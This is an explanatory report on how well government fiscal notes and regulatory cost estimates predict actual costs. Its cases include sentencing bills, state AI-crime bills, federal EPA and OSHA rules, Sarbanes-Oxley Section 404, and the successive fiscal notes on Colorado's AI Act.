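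### Fiscal notes on sentencing bills

Legislators often vote on sentencing laws without these forecasts. *Improving Budget Analysis of State Criminal Justice Reforms* (Leachman, Chettiar and Geare, 2012), a review for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, covers more than 600 significant sentencing and corrections bills that 49 states enacted from 2009 to 2011. About 40 percent of the bills had no fiscal note. About 15 percent of the notes gave no usable estimate, or stated only that the effect would be positive or negative.

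Twenty-nine states wrote notes that found a significant fiscal effect. Only 13 of them consistently described how they had reached their figures, and 15 looked no more than two years ahead. A two-year limit can hide savings as well as costs. For example, a drug treatment program costs money immediately but reduces prison spending later.

The review supports reforms that reduce imprisonment, and one of its three authors worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, so it focuses mainly on savings that legislators overlook. It did not compare any estimate with an outcome, so its counts are evidence of how complete the notes were, but not of how accurate the usable ones turned out to be.

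Virginia has one of the stricter systems. State law requires an impact statement for any bill that could increase the prison population. The sentencing commission projects the number of extra prisoners for each of six years and multiplies the highest number by the yearly operating cost per prisoner, which was $52,894 for the 2024 session. That amount appears on the face of the bill, and legislators must appropriate it if the bill passes. The commission looked at 19 other states and found that only Colorado had a similar funding requirement, and Colorado had suspended it until July 2025. Unlike the Kansas budget office, the commission writes a new statement whenever legislators amend a bill.

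The statement leaves out construction, court time, prosecutors and public defenders. It also uses the average cost per prisoner, although adding a few people to existing cells costs much less per person, and adding enough to require a new building costs much more. Legislators must set aside money based on operating costs, but that money goes into a fund that the state can spend only on capital projects.

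The larger difficulty is missing data. In 2023 the commission completed 290 statements and could not calculate an impact for about 80 percent of them. For those, the state's budget law requires a minimum figure of $50,000. This is less than the cost of holding one prisoner for a year, so it marks the cost as unknown, even though it looks like an estimate.

Most of these were bills that created a crime or widened the definition of an existing one. A bill introduced in 2023 would have replaced the $50,000 with a formula based on the average number of prison admissions per felony in the same penalty class. The commission objected that a few common crimes account for many of the admissions in a class, so the average could be far off for a particular new offense. The formula also left out sentence length. If 10 people a year enter prison for five years each, the state will hold 50 of them by the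 fifth year, and a count of that year's admissions would leave out 40.

### AI bills that create crimes

An analyst estimating the cost of a longer sentence for burglary can use data from years of burglary cases. For a new offense, analysts have no past arrests, convictions, or sentences to help them estimate how often police will find it, how often prosecutors will win, and how judges will punish it. Several state AI bills in 2025 and 2026 posed this problem.

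The North Carolina General Assembly's *Legislative Incarceration Fiscal Note* (2025) concerned a bill that would have made it a misdemeanor to create or distribute a deepfake, a fabricated recording or image of a real person, to harm someone or influence an election. Analysts wrote that they could not project the cost because no data existed on how many people the state might charge or convict, so they gave the cost of a single case. The courts would spend $346 and the public defense system $254, and 61 percent of people convicted at that level receive probation, which costs $3,931 per person.

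On those figures, a conviction would cost the state about $3,000 on average, not counting time in county jails, where people serve sentences for misdemeanors. A hundred convictions a year would cost about $300,000. A legislator with a rough idea of the number of cases could therefore use the note to estimate the total. The caveat that Virginia's commission raised applies here too, because the figures are averages for every misdemeanor of that class and deepfake cases may not resemble the others.

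The Louisiana Legislative Fiscal Office's *Fiscal Note* (2026) called the prison cost of a chatbot bill "indeterminable" because analysts did not know how many people courts would convict or how long the sentences would be. The bill would have imposed up to a year of imprisonment and a fine of up to $100,000 on anyone who knowingly or recklessly designed, developed or deployed a chatbot able to draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage them to kill themselves. The analysts did report that a prisoner costs $107.60 a day in a state facility and $29.39 in a local one.

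The maximum sentence allows a more specific estimate than the analysts gave. A full year costs about $39,300 in a state prison and $10,700 in a local facility, and the corrections department expected extra prisoners to end up in local facilities because it fills its own beds first. Even ten convictions a year, all with the maximum sentence in state prisons, would cost less than $400,000. The attorney general's office asked for $439,923 in the first year for three staff to handle civil enforcement. Prison would be one of the bill's smaller costs unless convictions were surprisingly common.

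*Artificial intelligence-crimes and offenses*, Chesnais's fiscal note on a 2026 Wyoming bill, also gave costs per person but no total. It listed $45,625 a year for a prisoner and $3,398 for a person under supervision in the community. The number of people courts would sentence was unknown.

When a new crime resembles an old one, analysts can use the old one's record to estimate the effect of the new law. Virginia's commission finds the most similar existing offense with a similar penalty and reports how many people are convicted of it and what sentences they receive. This might work for deepfakes used for harassment or extortion, though some offenders would have been charged under existing law anyway and so belong in the baseline. Recklessly designing a chatbot has no obvious older counterpart. Many of the likely defendants would be companies, which can be fined but not imprisoned.

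A Tennessee bill could have led to much longer sentences. According to the National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026), it would have made it a Class A felony, the most serious of the state's lettered felony classes, to train an AI model to engage in conduct ranging from encouraging suicide to features that most major chatbots already have. Legislators then replaced the text. The version that became law in May 2026 requires a state commission to study AI and report by the end of January 2027, according to the legislative tracking site FastDemocracy.

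Virginia's data suggest that a new felony takes about two years to reach its full effect, so a state that created an AI felony in 2026 would have little basis for a proper forecast before 2028.

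## Federal regulations: estimated and realized compliance costs

Nobody keeps a running count of what companies spend to comply with a regulation, so researchers who want to check a federal agency's estimate have to reconstruct the cost years later from surveys, market prices and engineering records. They usually find that the estimate was too high, but this finding is based on a small and unusual set of rules, and some of the largest errors were underestimates.

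### Counts of overestimates and underestimates

Harrington and colleagues published the main comparison of estimated and realized costs in 2000, covering 28 rules, mostly from EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The agencies had overestimated total cost for 14 rules and underestimated it for three. EPA's and OSHA's unit-cost estimates, by contrast, were often accurate, and the inaccurate ones were about as likely to be too low as too high.

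The 1999 draft by Harrington and colleagues has results for 25 rules. In it, unit cost usually means the cost of removing one unit of pollution, and quantity means the amount of pollution or exposure that a rule removed.

| What the agency estimated | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Could not tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity removed | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Unit cost | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
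| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The draft's abstract mentions six underestimates of total cost, but the rule-by-rule results contain only two, both for fairly small rules. Six is the number of underestimates of unit cost. For six of the 25 rules, the evidence was too thin to judge the total, so a rule missing from the table's "too high" and "too low" columns was not necessarily estimated accurately.

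Half of the unit-cost overestimates came from state and foreign agencies, which overestimated unit cost in six of their seven cases. Agencies also overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits or road tolls, and may have overestimated the eighth. Estimates of total cost seem to have improved after 1981, when the White House expanded its oversight of federal rules. Agencies overestimated the total cost of all five earlier federal rules in the sample. Among the later rules, they overestimated five, underestimated two and were accurate on four.

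Simpson reviewed ten surveys, including the one by Harrington and colleagues, and found more overestimates than underestimates in every one, though the margins varied a lot. A 2005 survey by the White House budget office had comparable figures for 40 rules, with 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 estimates that were about right. In a Dutch survey of eight environmental rules, the combined forecast of just over €12 billion was only 13 percent above the actual cost. The researchers who reported the Dutch result credited the country's good statistics.

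The ten surveys are not independent, because nine of the cases in the White House survey came from Harrington and colleagues. Two of the ten tested forecasts by industry, which has an obvious reason to exaggerate costs. In one of those, by Hart Hodges, all 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost. This is good evidence about lobbying but little evidence about the accuracy of government analysts' forecasts.

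*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) summarizes nine newer case studies from Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute. The studies contain 34 comparisons of forecasts with outcomes, of which 12 concern costs and 22 concern benefits or effectiveness. Ten of the 12 cost forecasts were too high, two were too low, and none fell within 25 percent of the outcome.

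Nine of those ten overestimates come from two of the case studies. Five come from a study that compared household appliance prices with the Department of Energy's forecasts for its efficiency standards. It attributed all price drops beyond the forecast to the standards, including any caused by unrelated advances in technology. It may also have missed some costs of owning the appliances, since buyers of front-loading washing machines later received compensation for mold. The other four are the results for four states in one study of sewage treatment loans. Morgenstern saw a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, but thought the cases were too few and too varied to support statistical conclusions.

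Fraas and colleagues were more cautious and did not reach a general conclusion about whether EPA's estimates run high. They reviewed 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules and could judge the estimate of total cost for only three. EPA had probably overestimated total cost for two of these and was about right on the third. The review also found that EPA had probably overestimated unit cost for four rules, at least for some of the firms covered, and had probably underestimated it for two.

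### An accurate unit cost and a wrong total

Harrington and colleagues traced much of the overestimation of total cost to errors in quantity. Suppose an agency caps emissions at 25 tons a year per plant, believing that the industry has 100 plants emitting 100 tons each and that removing a ton costs $2,000. It would forecast that the plants must remove 7,500 tons, at a cost of $15 million. The table compares that forecast with two possible outcomes. In one, the plants emitted only 60 tons each before the rule. In the other, they also emitted 60 tons each, but ten of them ignore the rule.

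| | Forecast | Plants already cleaner | Plants cleaner, and ten ignore the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants that comply | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Tons removed per plant | 75 | 35 | 35 |
| Cost per ton | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total cost | $15.0 million | $7.0 million | $6.3 million |

The agency forecasts the cost per ton correctly, but its total is more than twice the actual cost. The public also gets less than half of the pollution reduction that the agency promised, so the rule is no more cost-effective than forecast. Quantity errors can also make a forecast too low. If the industry had 150 plants, each polluting as much as the agency believed, the total cost would be $22.5 million.

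Several cases follow this pattern. OSHA's 1972 asbestos rule cost less than forecast because workers' initial exposure was lower than analysts had assumed. OSHA also overestimated how many workers its cotton dust rule would affect. EPA's analysts did not foresee that railroad deregulation and other changes unrelated to the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments would cut sulfur dioxide emissions by about two million tons. Fraas and colleagues found that an inaccurate baseline was the most common source of error in their sample, affecting eight of the 13 rules.

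Total costs are also lower when companies don't comply. In the 1999 draft, four of the 12 rules with overestimated total costs had compliance levels very different from what the agency had expected. Coke producers spent far less than forecast on OSHA's 1976 standard, mainly because many did not fully comply. OSHA expected lead smelters and similar plants to install engineering controls, but they mostly gave workers respirators and other protective gear, and the air in the plants stayed heavily contaminated for years.

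In both of these OSHA cases, compliance cost more per unit than the agency had estimated, so companies avoided it and total spending was lower than forecast. Someone looking only at the totals would conclude that OSHA had exaggerated the burden.

### Cheaper ways to comply

The usual explanation for overestimates is that companies find cheaper methods once they have to comply. Agencies generally estimate the cost of technology that already exists, partly because many statutes require them to show that companies can meet the standard. For example, within a year of OSHA's rule on vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make plastic, companies could buy a new process that removed the gas more efficiently during production. Their direct costs came to 20 to 25 percent of the forecast.

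Some innovations are very simple. Regulators once expected a proposed limit on a fungicide residue to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers changed how they managed their herds and had to destroy only three cows.

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how much the date of an estimate matters. A 1986 analysis overestimated the cost. At that time, nobody had a commercial process for making the compound used in most new American car air conditioners from 1991. EPA's 1988 analysis, done after two years of intense research by industry, was more accurate. If regulators had imposed the limits in 1986, the cost might have been close to the first estimate. A delay can therefore make a forecast look exaggerated even if it was reasonable at the time.

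The best-known case is the 1990 program that let power companies trade permits to emit sulfur dioxide. Some early industry forecasts ran as high as $1,500 per ton removed, but by early 1999 permits cost about $150. Smokestack scrubbers removed about 95 percent of the gas instead of the 80 to 85 percent analysts had assumed, and old boilers could burn much more low-sulfur coal than engineers had thought possible.

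But the permit price measures the cost of removing one more ton, so it leaves out what many companies had already spent on expensive scrubbers. Fraas and colleagues report that researchers put total compliance costs at about $700 million to $900 million a year in 1995 and 1996. EPA had forecast $700 million to $1.5 billion. Its forecast of total cost was therefore quite accurate, at least in the early years, even though people cite this case most often as an overestimate.

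Counting on new technology can also make estimates too low. EPA expected refiners to soon be able to make large volumes of ethanol from grasses and crop waste, but the industry did not produce them. The price of the credits that refiners needed under the renewable fuel rule exceeded EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 percent in 2013 and again in 2014. Speculation probably explains some of the peak, but average prices were also well above the estimate. Forecasters face a similar choice about whether to count on AI tools that help companies write and check compliance documents.

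Companies may also comply in ways that analysts never considered, as they did for ten of the 13 rules that Fraas and colleagues reviewed. EPA expected most car plants to meet a limit on toxic paint fumes by installing expensive equipment to clean their exhaust. Manufacturers instead worked with their paint suppliers on new formulas and used them across all their plants, which spread the cost. EPA had assumed that each plant would decide alone. Some paper mills responded to a rule on bleaching by making less bleached paper. EPA also expected railroads to rebuild most long-distance locomotives to a new standard within ten years, but they rebuilt only 6 percent, apparently choosing higher running costs instead.

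### Estimating practices that push figures up

Three common rulemaking practices could produce overestimates even if technology never changed. First, agencies often soften a rule while writing it. Morgenstern and Landy, cited by Harrington and colleagues, found cost-saving changes in all twelve rules they studied. Some changes come just days before publication, often without the agency's economists, so the published estimate may be for a stricter rule than the final one. The same thing happened with Kansas fiscal notes, where every amendment in the auditors' sample made the bill cheaper. Harrington and colleagues knew of no formal study of how often federal agencies fail to update their figures, and relied on anecdotes.

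Agencies can also change a rule after it takes effect. EPA forecast that a 1986 ban on the weedkiller dinoseb would cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. It then let farmers in several southern states use a different weedkiller, paraquat, and they saved about $400,000 a year. Paraquat also harms the environment, so the revised rule was cheaper but probably did less good.

Some estimates are maximums. The EPA office that regulated industrial wastewater routinely tried to publish an upper bound, partly because an underestimate could embarrass the agency or weaken the rule in court. An agency can also end up with a maximum unintentionally when it asks companies what compliance would cost. A company has little reason to pay for careful engineering before a rule is final, so it may quote the price of standard equipment. As with the Kansas tax credit, readers can easily mistake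 such a maximum for a forecast.

The third habit is that agencies correct underestimates more often than overestimates. Companies complain when an estimate is far below their likely costs, and the agency may then raise the figure or relax the rule. Few people object when an estimate is far too high. Harrington and colleagues cite OSHA's formaldehyde rule, where analysts estimated costs too high because they overlooked an important substitute chemical. They thought it quite likely that someone would have caught the mistake if it had made the estimate too low.

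Incentives might explain why regulation differs from public construction and defense, which are known for cost overruns. An agency and its contractor both want a project to go ahead, so neither gains by pointing out that an estimate is too low, whereas a regulated company usually does.

### How well the finding holds up

Researchers have studied the actual effects of only a tiny share of federal rules. A 2016 article in *Regulation*, a magazine published by the libertarian Cato Institute, estimated that the government issues about 80 major rules a year and that perhaps two or three get such a study. Agencies seldom do these studies themselves, since a good result would only show that they did their job properly and a bad one would embarrass them.

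Researchers also don't choose rules at random. Eight of the 25 rules that Harrington and colleagues studied used permit trading or similar incentives, which accounted for a tiny fraction of regulation at the time. Permit markets are easy to study because their prices are public, and economists like them. Agencies overestimated costs most consistently for incentive-based rules, so Harrington and colleagues worried that their sample exaggerated the problem. Resources for the Future tried to avoid this bias by studying whole classes of rules, but the data were not good enough, and it chose most of its cases through competitions for research proposals. Of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, 11 were about the sulfur dioxide program.

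Selection may also work in the opposite direction. Nobody can observe the cost of a rule that an agency abandoned. If agencies tend to drop rules with high cost estimates, the rules that survive will include a disproportionate share whose costs they underestimated. It is hard to know how large this effect is.

Companies supply much of the data on realized costs. For the locomotive rule, the researcher relied mainly on a single industry expert, and for the paint rule, the data came from a survey of nine plants. A company that wants a lighter rule has a reason to report high costs both before and after the rule takes effect. But inflated reports of realized costs would make official estimates look too low, so they can't explain why researchers keep finding that estimates were too high. If anything, the agencies' overestimates may be larger than researchers have found.

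Whether a cost estimate counts as too high or too low also depends on which forecast researchers compare with actual costs. The second phase of the sulfur dioxide program appears as an overestimate in the 1999 draft and as an underestimate in Morgenstern's summary. Harrington and colleagues used model projections as the forecast, while the later study used the cheapest possible solution and found that actual costs in 2002 were higher. Almost a quarter of the generating units were not using the least-cost method, partly because of state politics.

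Simpson's point that a few very expensive rules can make an unbiased forecaster look biased applies to all of these surveys. Few data exist for a better test. Of the 28 rules in the study by Harrington and colleagues, Simpson could use only seven, because the others lacked figures for both estimated and realized total cost. Simpson concluded that officials should not start applying a blanket reduction to cost estimates.

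The *Regulation* article claims the opposite bias, that agencies inflate benefits and "low-ball" costs, but its evidence is almost entirely about benefits. It cites the Resources for the Future studies to show that regulators often overestimated benefits, but omits the studies' cost comparisons, most of which were also overestimates. A forecaster can safely conclude from this literature only that errors are large, that agencies overestimate total cost more often than they underestimate it, and that they are about as likely to be wrong about how much a rule will change as about the cost of each change.

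### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

None of these habits kept the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, from making a very large underestimate. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404(a) of the act requires a public company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep its financial reports accurate. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to report on those controls. Both requirements resemble the audit duties that some states now place on AI developers.

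The SEC issued its rules in June 2003. According to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2003), a report to Congress on the rules, the Commission estimated that they would cost about $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company. It based this on 3,792,888 hours of company staff time and $481 million for outside professionals. These figures imply roughly 13,600 companies, each with about 280 hours of staff time and $35,000 of outside help. The estimate covered the managers' assessment of the controls but not the auditor's fee for reporting on them.

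The best-known figures on actual spending come from surveys by Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of corporate finance officers. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* reported that 217 companies spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year. The companies had also underestimated their own costs, as the table shows.

| Figure | Who it covers | Average per company |
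| --- | --- | --- |
| SEC estimate, June 2003 | About 13,600 companies, without auditors' fees | $91,000 |
| Companies' forecast, early 2004 | 321 companies | Just under $2 million |
| Companies' forecast, July 2004 | FEI survey | $3.14 million |
| Actual cost, first year | 217 companies | $4.36 million |
| Actual cost, 2005 | 238 larger companies | $3.8 million |
| Actual cost, 2006 | 172 larger companies | $2.9 million |
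| Actual cost, 2007 | 168 larger companies | $1.7 million |

The 48-fold gap between the SEC's estimate of $91,000 and the survey's average of $4.36 million overstates the SEC's error. The survey's figure includes $1.30 million in auditors' fees, which the SEC had not tried to estimate. Without them, the average is $3.06 million. The surveyed companies also had average revenues of $5 billion, while the SEC's average included thousands of small firms. The SEC's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* extended the deadline for the smallest companies again in 2006, so those companies had not yet filed a report when FEI ran its early surveys.

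Even so, the SEC's estimate was far too low. At $3.06 million each, the 217 companies spent about $660 million, more than half of what the SEC expected all 13,600 companies to spend, though they were fewer than 2 percent of the total. The gap is similar when measured in hours, which don't depend on wages. CFO magazine reported that 172 larger companies used an average of 18,070 hours of staff time in 2006, the third year. Together they used 3.1 million hours, about four-fifths of the SEC's estimate for all companies. These figures are self-reported, and finance officers disliked the rule, but they would have had to exaggerate enormously for the SEC's estimate to be right.

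The SEC's acting chief accountant at the time later explained in Compliance Week that the staff had not fully understood how much work it would take to judge whether controls were effective. Companies' controls were also in worse condition than the staff had thought, although federal law had required public companies to keep adequate accounting controls since 1977. Part of the expense went to catching up with the older law. Companies and auditors also did substantially more work than necessary.

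Timing made the problem worse. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, issued its detailed standard for these audits only in 2004, so the SEC had estimated the cost before anyone had settled what an adequate review involved. Larger companies then had less than a year to comply. In the PCAOB's *Panel on Sarbanes-Oxley Act Compliance*, a November 2005 speech, a board member described a shortage of experienced staff and called the change the biggest in auditors' work in 70 years. When every large company needs the same scarce specialists at the same time, a forecast based on ordinary fees will be too low. Estimates for AI audits may have the same problem.

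Complaints from companies did not correct the estimate, though they are supposed to when a figure is too low. The SEC received more than 200 comments, some of which warned of higher audit fees. But companies can correct an estimate only if they know their own costs. In a survey that PR News reported in early 2004, companies expected to need an average of 12,000 hours of staff time. Companies in the third year, even with some practice, were using 50% more than that, though the later sample contained larger firms.

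Costs then fell. Companies cut staff time by 12 percent and spending on consultants and software by 23 percent in 2005, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year*. Auditors' fees dropped by 13 percent that year but barely changed in 2006. Much of the early saving probably came from finishing one-time work, such as documenting controls for the first time, and from learning which checks mattered. The SEC (2007) issued guidance and amended its rules to make the reviews more efficient, and the average cost for 2007 was $1.7 million. FEI (2008) warned that different companies answered each year, so the size of the final drop is uncertain.

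The 2007 average was still almost 19 times the SEC's estimate, although it included auditors' fees and came from larger companies. The SEC had published one annual figure for all companies and all years, which could not have been right for both a small firm and a multinational, or for both the first year, when the average cost was $4.36 million, and the fourth, when it was $1.7 million.

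## Colorado's AI Act: a fiscal note that required no money

The SEC's estimate of the cost of Section 404 was badly wrong. Colorado's analysts did not estimate what state agencies would spend to comply with the state's 2024 AI law, because they thought it covered almost none of the agencies' software. Some agencies read the law differently, the software changed, and about fifteen months later officials were discussing costs of millions of dollars a year.

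Senate Bill 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act, was the first broad state law on AI in the United States. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. Legislators wanted to protect people from discrimination when software helps decide whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. Developers of such software would have to document it, and organizations that used it would have to assess its risks, tell people about it and let them appeal its decisions. Those organizations included state agencies, so the state would have to pay for compliance as well as enforcement. The requirements were to take effect on February 1, 2026.

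### Two readings of one definition

The Colorado Legislative Council Staff, the legislature's nonpartisan analysts, published three versions of the fiscal note in 2024, and none called for an appropriation. The April version did not address agencies' own use of AI. The analysts assumed that the trial courts could absorb any new cases, but they did not list the Judicial Department among the offices they consulted. The staff's *Revised Fiscal Note* (2024), dated May 4, added that agencies using AI would have to pay for documentation, testing and appeals, but it gave no amount and left agencies to request the money in later budgets.

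The final version of the fiscal note came out on August 12, almost three months after Polis signed the bill. In it, the Colorado Legislative Council Staff disclosed that it disagreed with an estimate from the Judicial Department, which runs the courts and supervises people on probation. The department had estimated that it needed $673,957 and 7.6 full-time-equivalent positions in the 2024-25 budget year, and $650,241 and 7.3 positions in the next. Most of this was for probation. Neither earlier version mentions the estimate, so legislators who relied on the published notes did not know about it when they voted.

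The department assumed that the law applied to any work a computer did in place of a human. Its probation division uses a case management system that gives each person a risk score. Under that reading, staff would have to document the system, assess its risks, and handle appeals from people who disputed the results.

The analysts read the definition of an AI system more narrowly, and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025) explained their reasoning a year later. Most state systems that decide on benefits and similar matters follow rules people programmed to match legal requirements, and do not use generative AI or similar methods. The analysts concluded that the law did not clearly apply to any existing state system. Because they counted no covered systems, the hours needed for each one did not affect the estimate.

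A risk score is hard to classify under either reading. People may have written the formula behind it, but the score is also a prediction about a particular person. An analyst who is unsure about a quantity can publish a range, but the uncertainty here was over a yes-or-no question. The cost was either nothing or about $650,000 a year, so a midpoint of $325,000 would have been wrong under both readings. The analysts could have published both figures in May, with the assumption behind each. Legislators would then have known that one definition could change one department's costs by more than $600,000 a year, and they could have settled the question in the bill's text.

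The analysts also left the money out because agencies had until 2026 to review their systems and request funding. This was a good reason to omit the department's first-year figure, since the department wanted staff from July 2024, 19 months before the duties began. It was a weaker reason for giving no estimate for 2025-26, when the law would apply.

### Seven staff requested, half a post granted

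In 2025 the Judicial Department asked for 7.0 FTE to comply with the law. The legislature's Joint Budget Committee, which drafts the state budget, gave it 0.5. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025), the committee based the grant on the department's view that the law covered the probation system, so it accepted the department's reading of coverage but not its staffing request. The law would have applied for only five months of that budget year, but five-twelfths of 7.0 is still almost 3 FTE. The committee may have doubted the workload or been short of money. Either way, the 0.5 FTE does not measure what compliance would have cost.

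A failed 2025 bill from the law's sponsors would have made clear that the probation systems were not "high-risk", the category with the strictest duties. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318* (2025) removed the half post from the estimate and projected a saving of $71,834 in the first year.

Polis then called a special session for August 2025, mainly to deal with a $1.2 billion revenue shortfall, and also asked legislators to revisit the AI law. Denver7's *Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session* reported that a state presentation put the cost to state agencies at $2.5 million to $5 million. Representative Brianna Titone, one of the law's main sponsors, was stunned because she remembered a fiscal note that required no appropriation and predicted very little effect on any agency.

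The governor's office replied that agencies expected new work and would need extra money in January unless legislators changed the law. The Judicial Department now expected to spend at least $1.4 million, up from an earlier estimate of $700,000. The office added that appropriating money when the law passed would have been unusual because the law was not due to apply for two fiscal years.

The reply explains why the 2024 note required no appropriation, but not why the analysts gave no estimate for 2025-26, even though the Judicial Department had produced one for that year. The analysts' account rests mainly on coverage. Titone described the note correctly. Both sides had reasons to favor their numbers. Polis had already asked legislators in May to delay the law until January 2027, and a high cost helped his case. The parts of the statement that Denver7 published did not show how officials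 had calculated the $2.5 million to $5 million.

### Software that changed after the vote

Part of the increase came from changes in software that no one could have predicted from the bill's text. The analysts noted in 2025 that many ordinary products, including ones that state agencies used, had gained generative AI features since the law passed. A vendor's update could bring a program under the law that had been outside it in May 2024, without any decision by legislators or the agency. The Governor's Office of Information Technology, which runs most of the executive branch's computer systems, began to catalog these products and evaluate their risks. Agencies still disagreed about which systems the law covered.

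EPA could count the railroads and car plants covered by the earlier federal rules, even though those firms might respond in unexpected ways. A count of Colorado's AI systems in 2024 would have been out of date before the law applied, and the number would have kept growing every year afterward. Analysts could have allowed for this by forecasting how many products would add AI features, much as Virginia's sentencing analysts adjust their estimates of future convictions.

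### What repeal would have saved

During the special session, legislators considered several bills to change the law. The analysts' estimates of them look contradictory unless the reader knows the baseline.

| Bill | Effect on the 2024 law | State cost in 2026-27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 25B-008 | Repeal | −$66,745 |
| HB 25B-1008, as introduced | Repeal, with lighter disclosure rules instead | −$66,745 |
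| HB 25B-1009 | Narrower scope, start delayed to August 2027 | $0 |
| SB 25B-004, as introduced | Replacement with a broader definition | At least $7,057,796 |
| SB 25B-004, as enacted | Start delayed to June 30, 2026 | $0 |

For all of them, the analysts used the same kind of baseline as in their 2026 note and treated the start of the 2024 law as already funded. The only money agencies had received for it was for half a post in the Judicial Department, so repealing the entire law would have saved only the money for that half post (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-008*, 2025). The analysts reached the same figure for the introduced version of the repeal and replacement bill (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *HB 25B-1008*, 2025).

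HB 25B-1009 would have limited the 2024 law to decisions about employment or public safety and exempted many small businesses and local governments. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1009* (2025), the information technology office still expected to need $5.4 million and 33 FTE a year, the Judicial Department $839,000 and 6.8 FTE, and the Department of Regulatory Agencies $141,000 and 1.0 FTE. The analysts left the total, about $6.4 million a year, out of their estimate because they attributed these costs to the 2024 law.

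In 2024 the analysts deferred the cost of the AI Act to future budgets, and in 2025 they treated it as already settled. Each choice follows normal practice for fiscal notes, but together they left the cost out of every note. A legislator comparing the notes would have concluded that keeping or repealing the law would have little effect on the budget, even though agencies were asking for millions to comply with it.

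SB 25B-004 got a large estimate because it would have covered more than the 2024 law. Its definition included any computational process that used data analytics to produce simplified outputs that helped people make decisions, and the information technology office counted at least 19 state systems that fit. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's fiscal note for the introduced version, *SB 25B-004* (2025), has the most detailed arithmetic in the series.

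The analysts expected the probation system to affect about 71,000 people a year, each of whom would receive a disclosure. Sending the disclosures would take 7.2 FTE, which works out to about 11 minutes each. The analysts assumed that 10 percent of the people would challenge the findings and that each challenge would take 90 minutes, or 10,650 hours (6.0 FTE) in all. Legal and technical support added 0.9 FTE, for a total of 14.1 FTE and $1.7 million a year.

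The 10 percent is the least certain of these inputs, because nobody had yet been able to challenge a score under such a law. If 20 percent of people had challenged their scores, the department would have needed another 6.0 FTE, at a cost of roughly $700,000 a year. Readers can see this assumption and change it, which they could not do with the state's range of $2.5 million to $5 million.

The analysts called the estimate preliminary because they were short of time. It left out universities, school districts, local governments and several state departments. A committee amended the bill on the day they published the estimate. The Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2025) then added two more departments and raised the first-year appropriation from $4.2 million to $4.8 million. Legislators later removed everything from the bill except a delay, and Polis signed it on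 August 28.

The technology office's estimates barely changed with the scope of the law. It expected to spend $5.4 million a year under the narrow HB 25B-1009 and almost exactly the same under the broad SB 25B-004. Most of the expense may have been for checking every state system to see whether the law applied, which would take just as much work under a narrower law, or the office may have reused one number. The Judicial Department's estimates rose with the scope, from $839,000 for the narrow bill to at least $1.4 million for the existing law and $1.7 million for the broad bill.

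### The technology office asks for money

The 2024 analysts had expected agencies to request money through the annual budget, and in early 2026 the technology office did. In a March memo, *Staff Recommendation for JBC Referral of OIT R1 (SB-205 AI Compliance)*, budget analyst McLeer (2026) advised the budget committee to send the request to the legislature's Joint Technology Committee, which had technical staff.

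Citizen Portal's *OIT asks for 3.5 FTE to meet SB 24-205 obligations* (2026), a machine-written summary that may contain mistakes, describes how the office later justified part of its staffing request. The office had handled about 150 requests from agencies to use generative AI and expected about 500 a year. Three-quarters would take six hours to evaluate and the rest twelve, for an average of 7.5 hours and a total of 3,750 hours a year. The office converted that into 2.5 FTE and added 1.0 for notices, appeals and related duties.

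Officials at the hearing said products were hard to classify. An AI coding assistant, for example, might be low-risk in general but become high-risk when staff used it on legally protected student records, so the same product could count as high-risk in one agency and not in another. The office said it had no definitive interpretation from the attorney general and was relying on its own working definitions.

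Four days later, according to Citizen Portal's *Joint Technology Committee votes 4–1 to recommend denying $5.2 million OIT R1* (2026), the committee recommended refusing the office's full request. At the pay rates in the 2025 notes, 3.5 staff would account for only about a tenth of the $5.2 million.

### The replacement and its two estimates

By then the AI company xAI was also challenging the law in federal court, in a suit against Attorney General Phil Weiser. On April 27, 2026, the US District Court ordered him not to start enforcing the 2024 law, or any law amending it, until he had finished writing rules and the court had ruled in the case. Any enforcement cost now depended on when the court ruled as well as on how companies behaved.

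Legislators were about to replace the law anyway. SB 26-189 drops the duty to assess risks and focuses on notices, explanations and human review for people affected by automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software that uses personal data to help make decisions about them. ADMT includes software that scores people, but the law covers only certain fields, such as employment, lending, housing and essential government services, and probation is not listed. That may be why the notes no longer include the Judicial Department's request for probation staff.

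The first estimate, in the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) of May 4, was $120,596. A revised version two days later lowered it to $56,286. All the money was for consulting interested parties and writing the rules.

| | May 4 | May 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant attorney general | 0.8 FTE | 0.4 FTE |
| Pay | $92,379 | $46,190 |
| Centrally budgeted costs, such as insurance | $20,193 | $10,096 |
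| Equipment and operating costs | $8,024 | $0 |
| Total | $120,596 | $56,286 |

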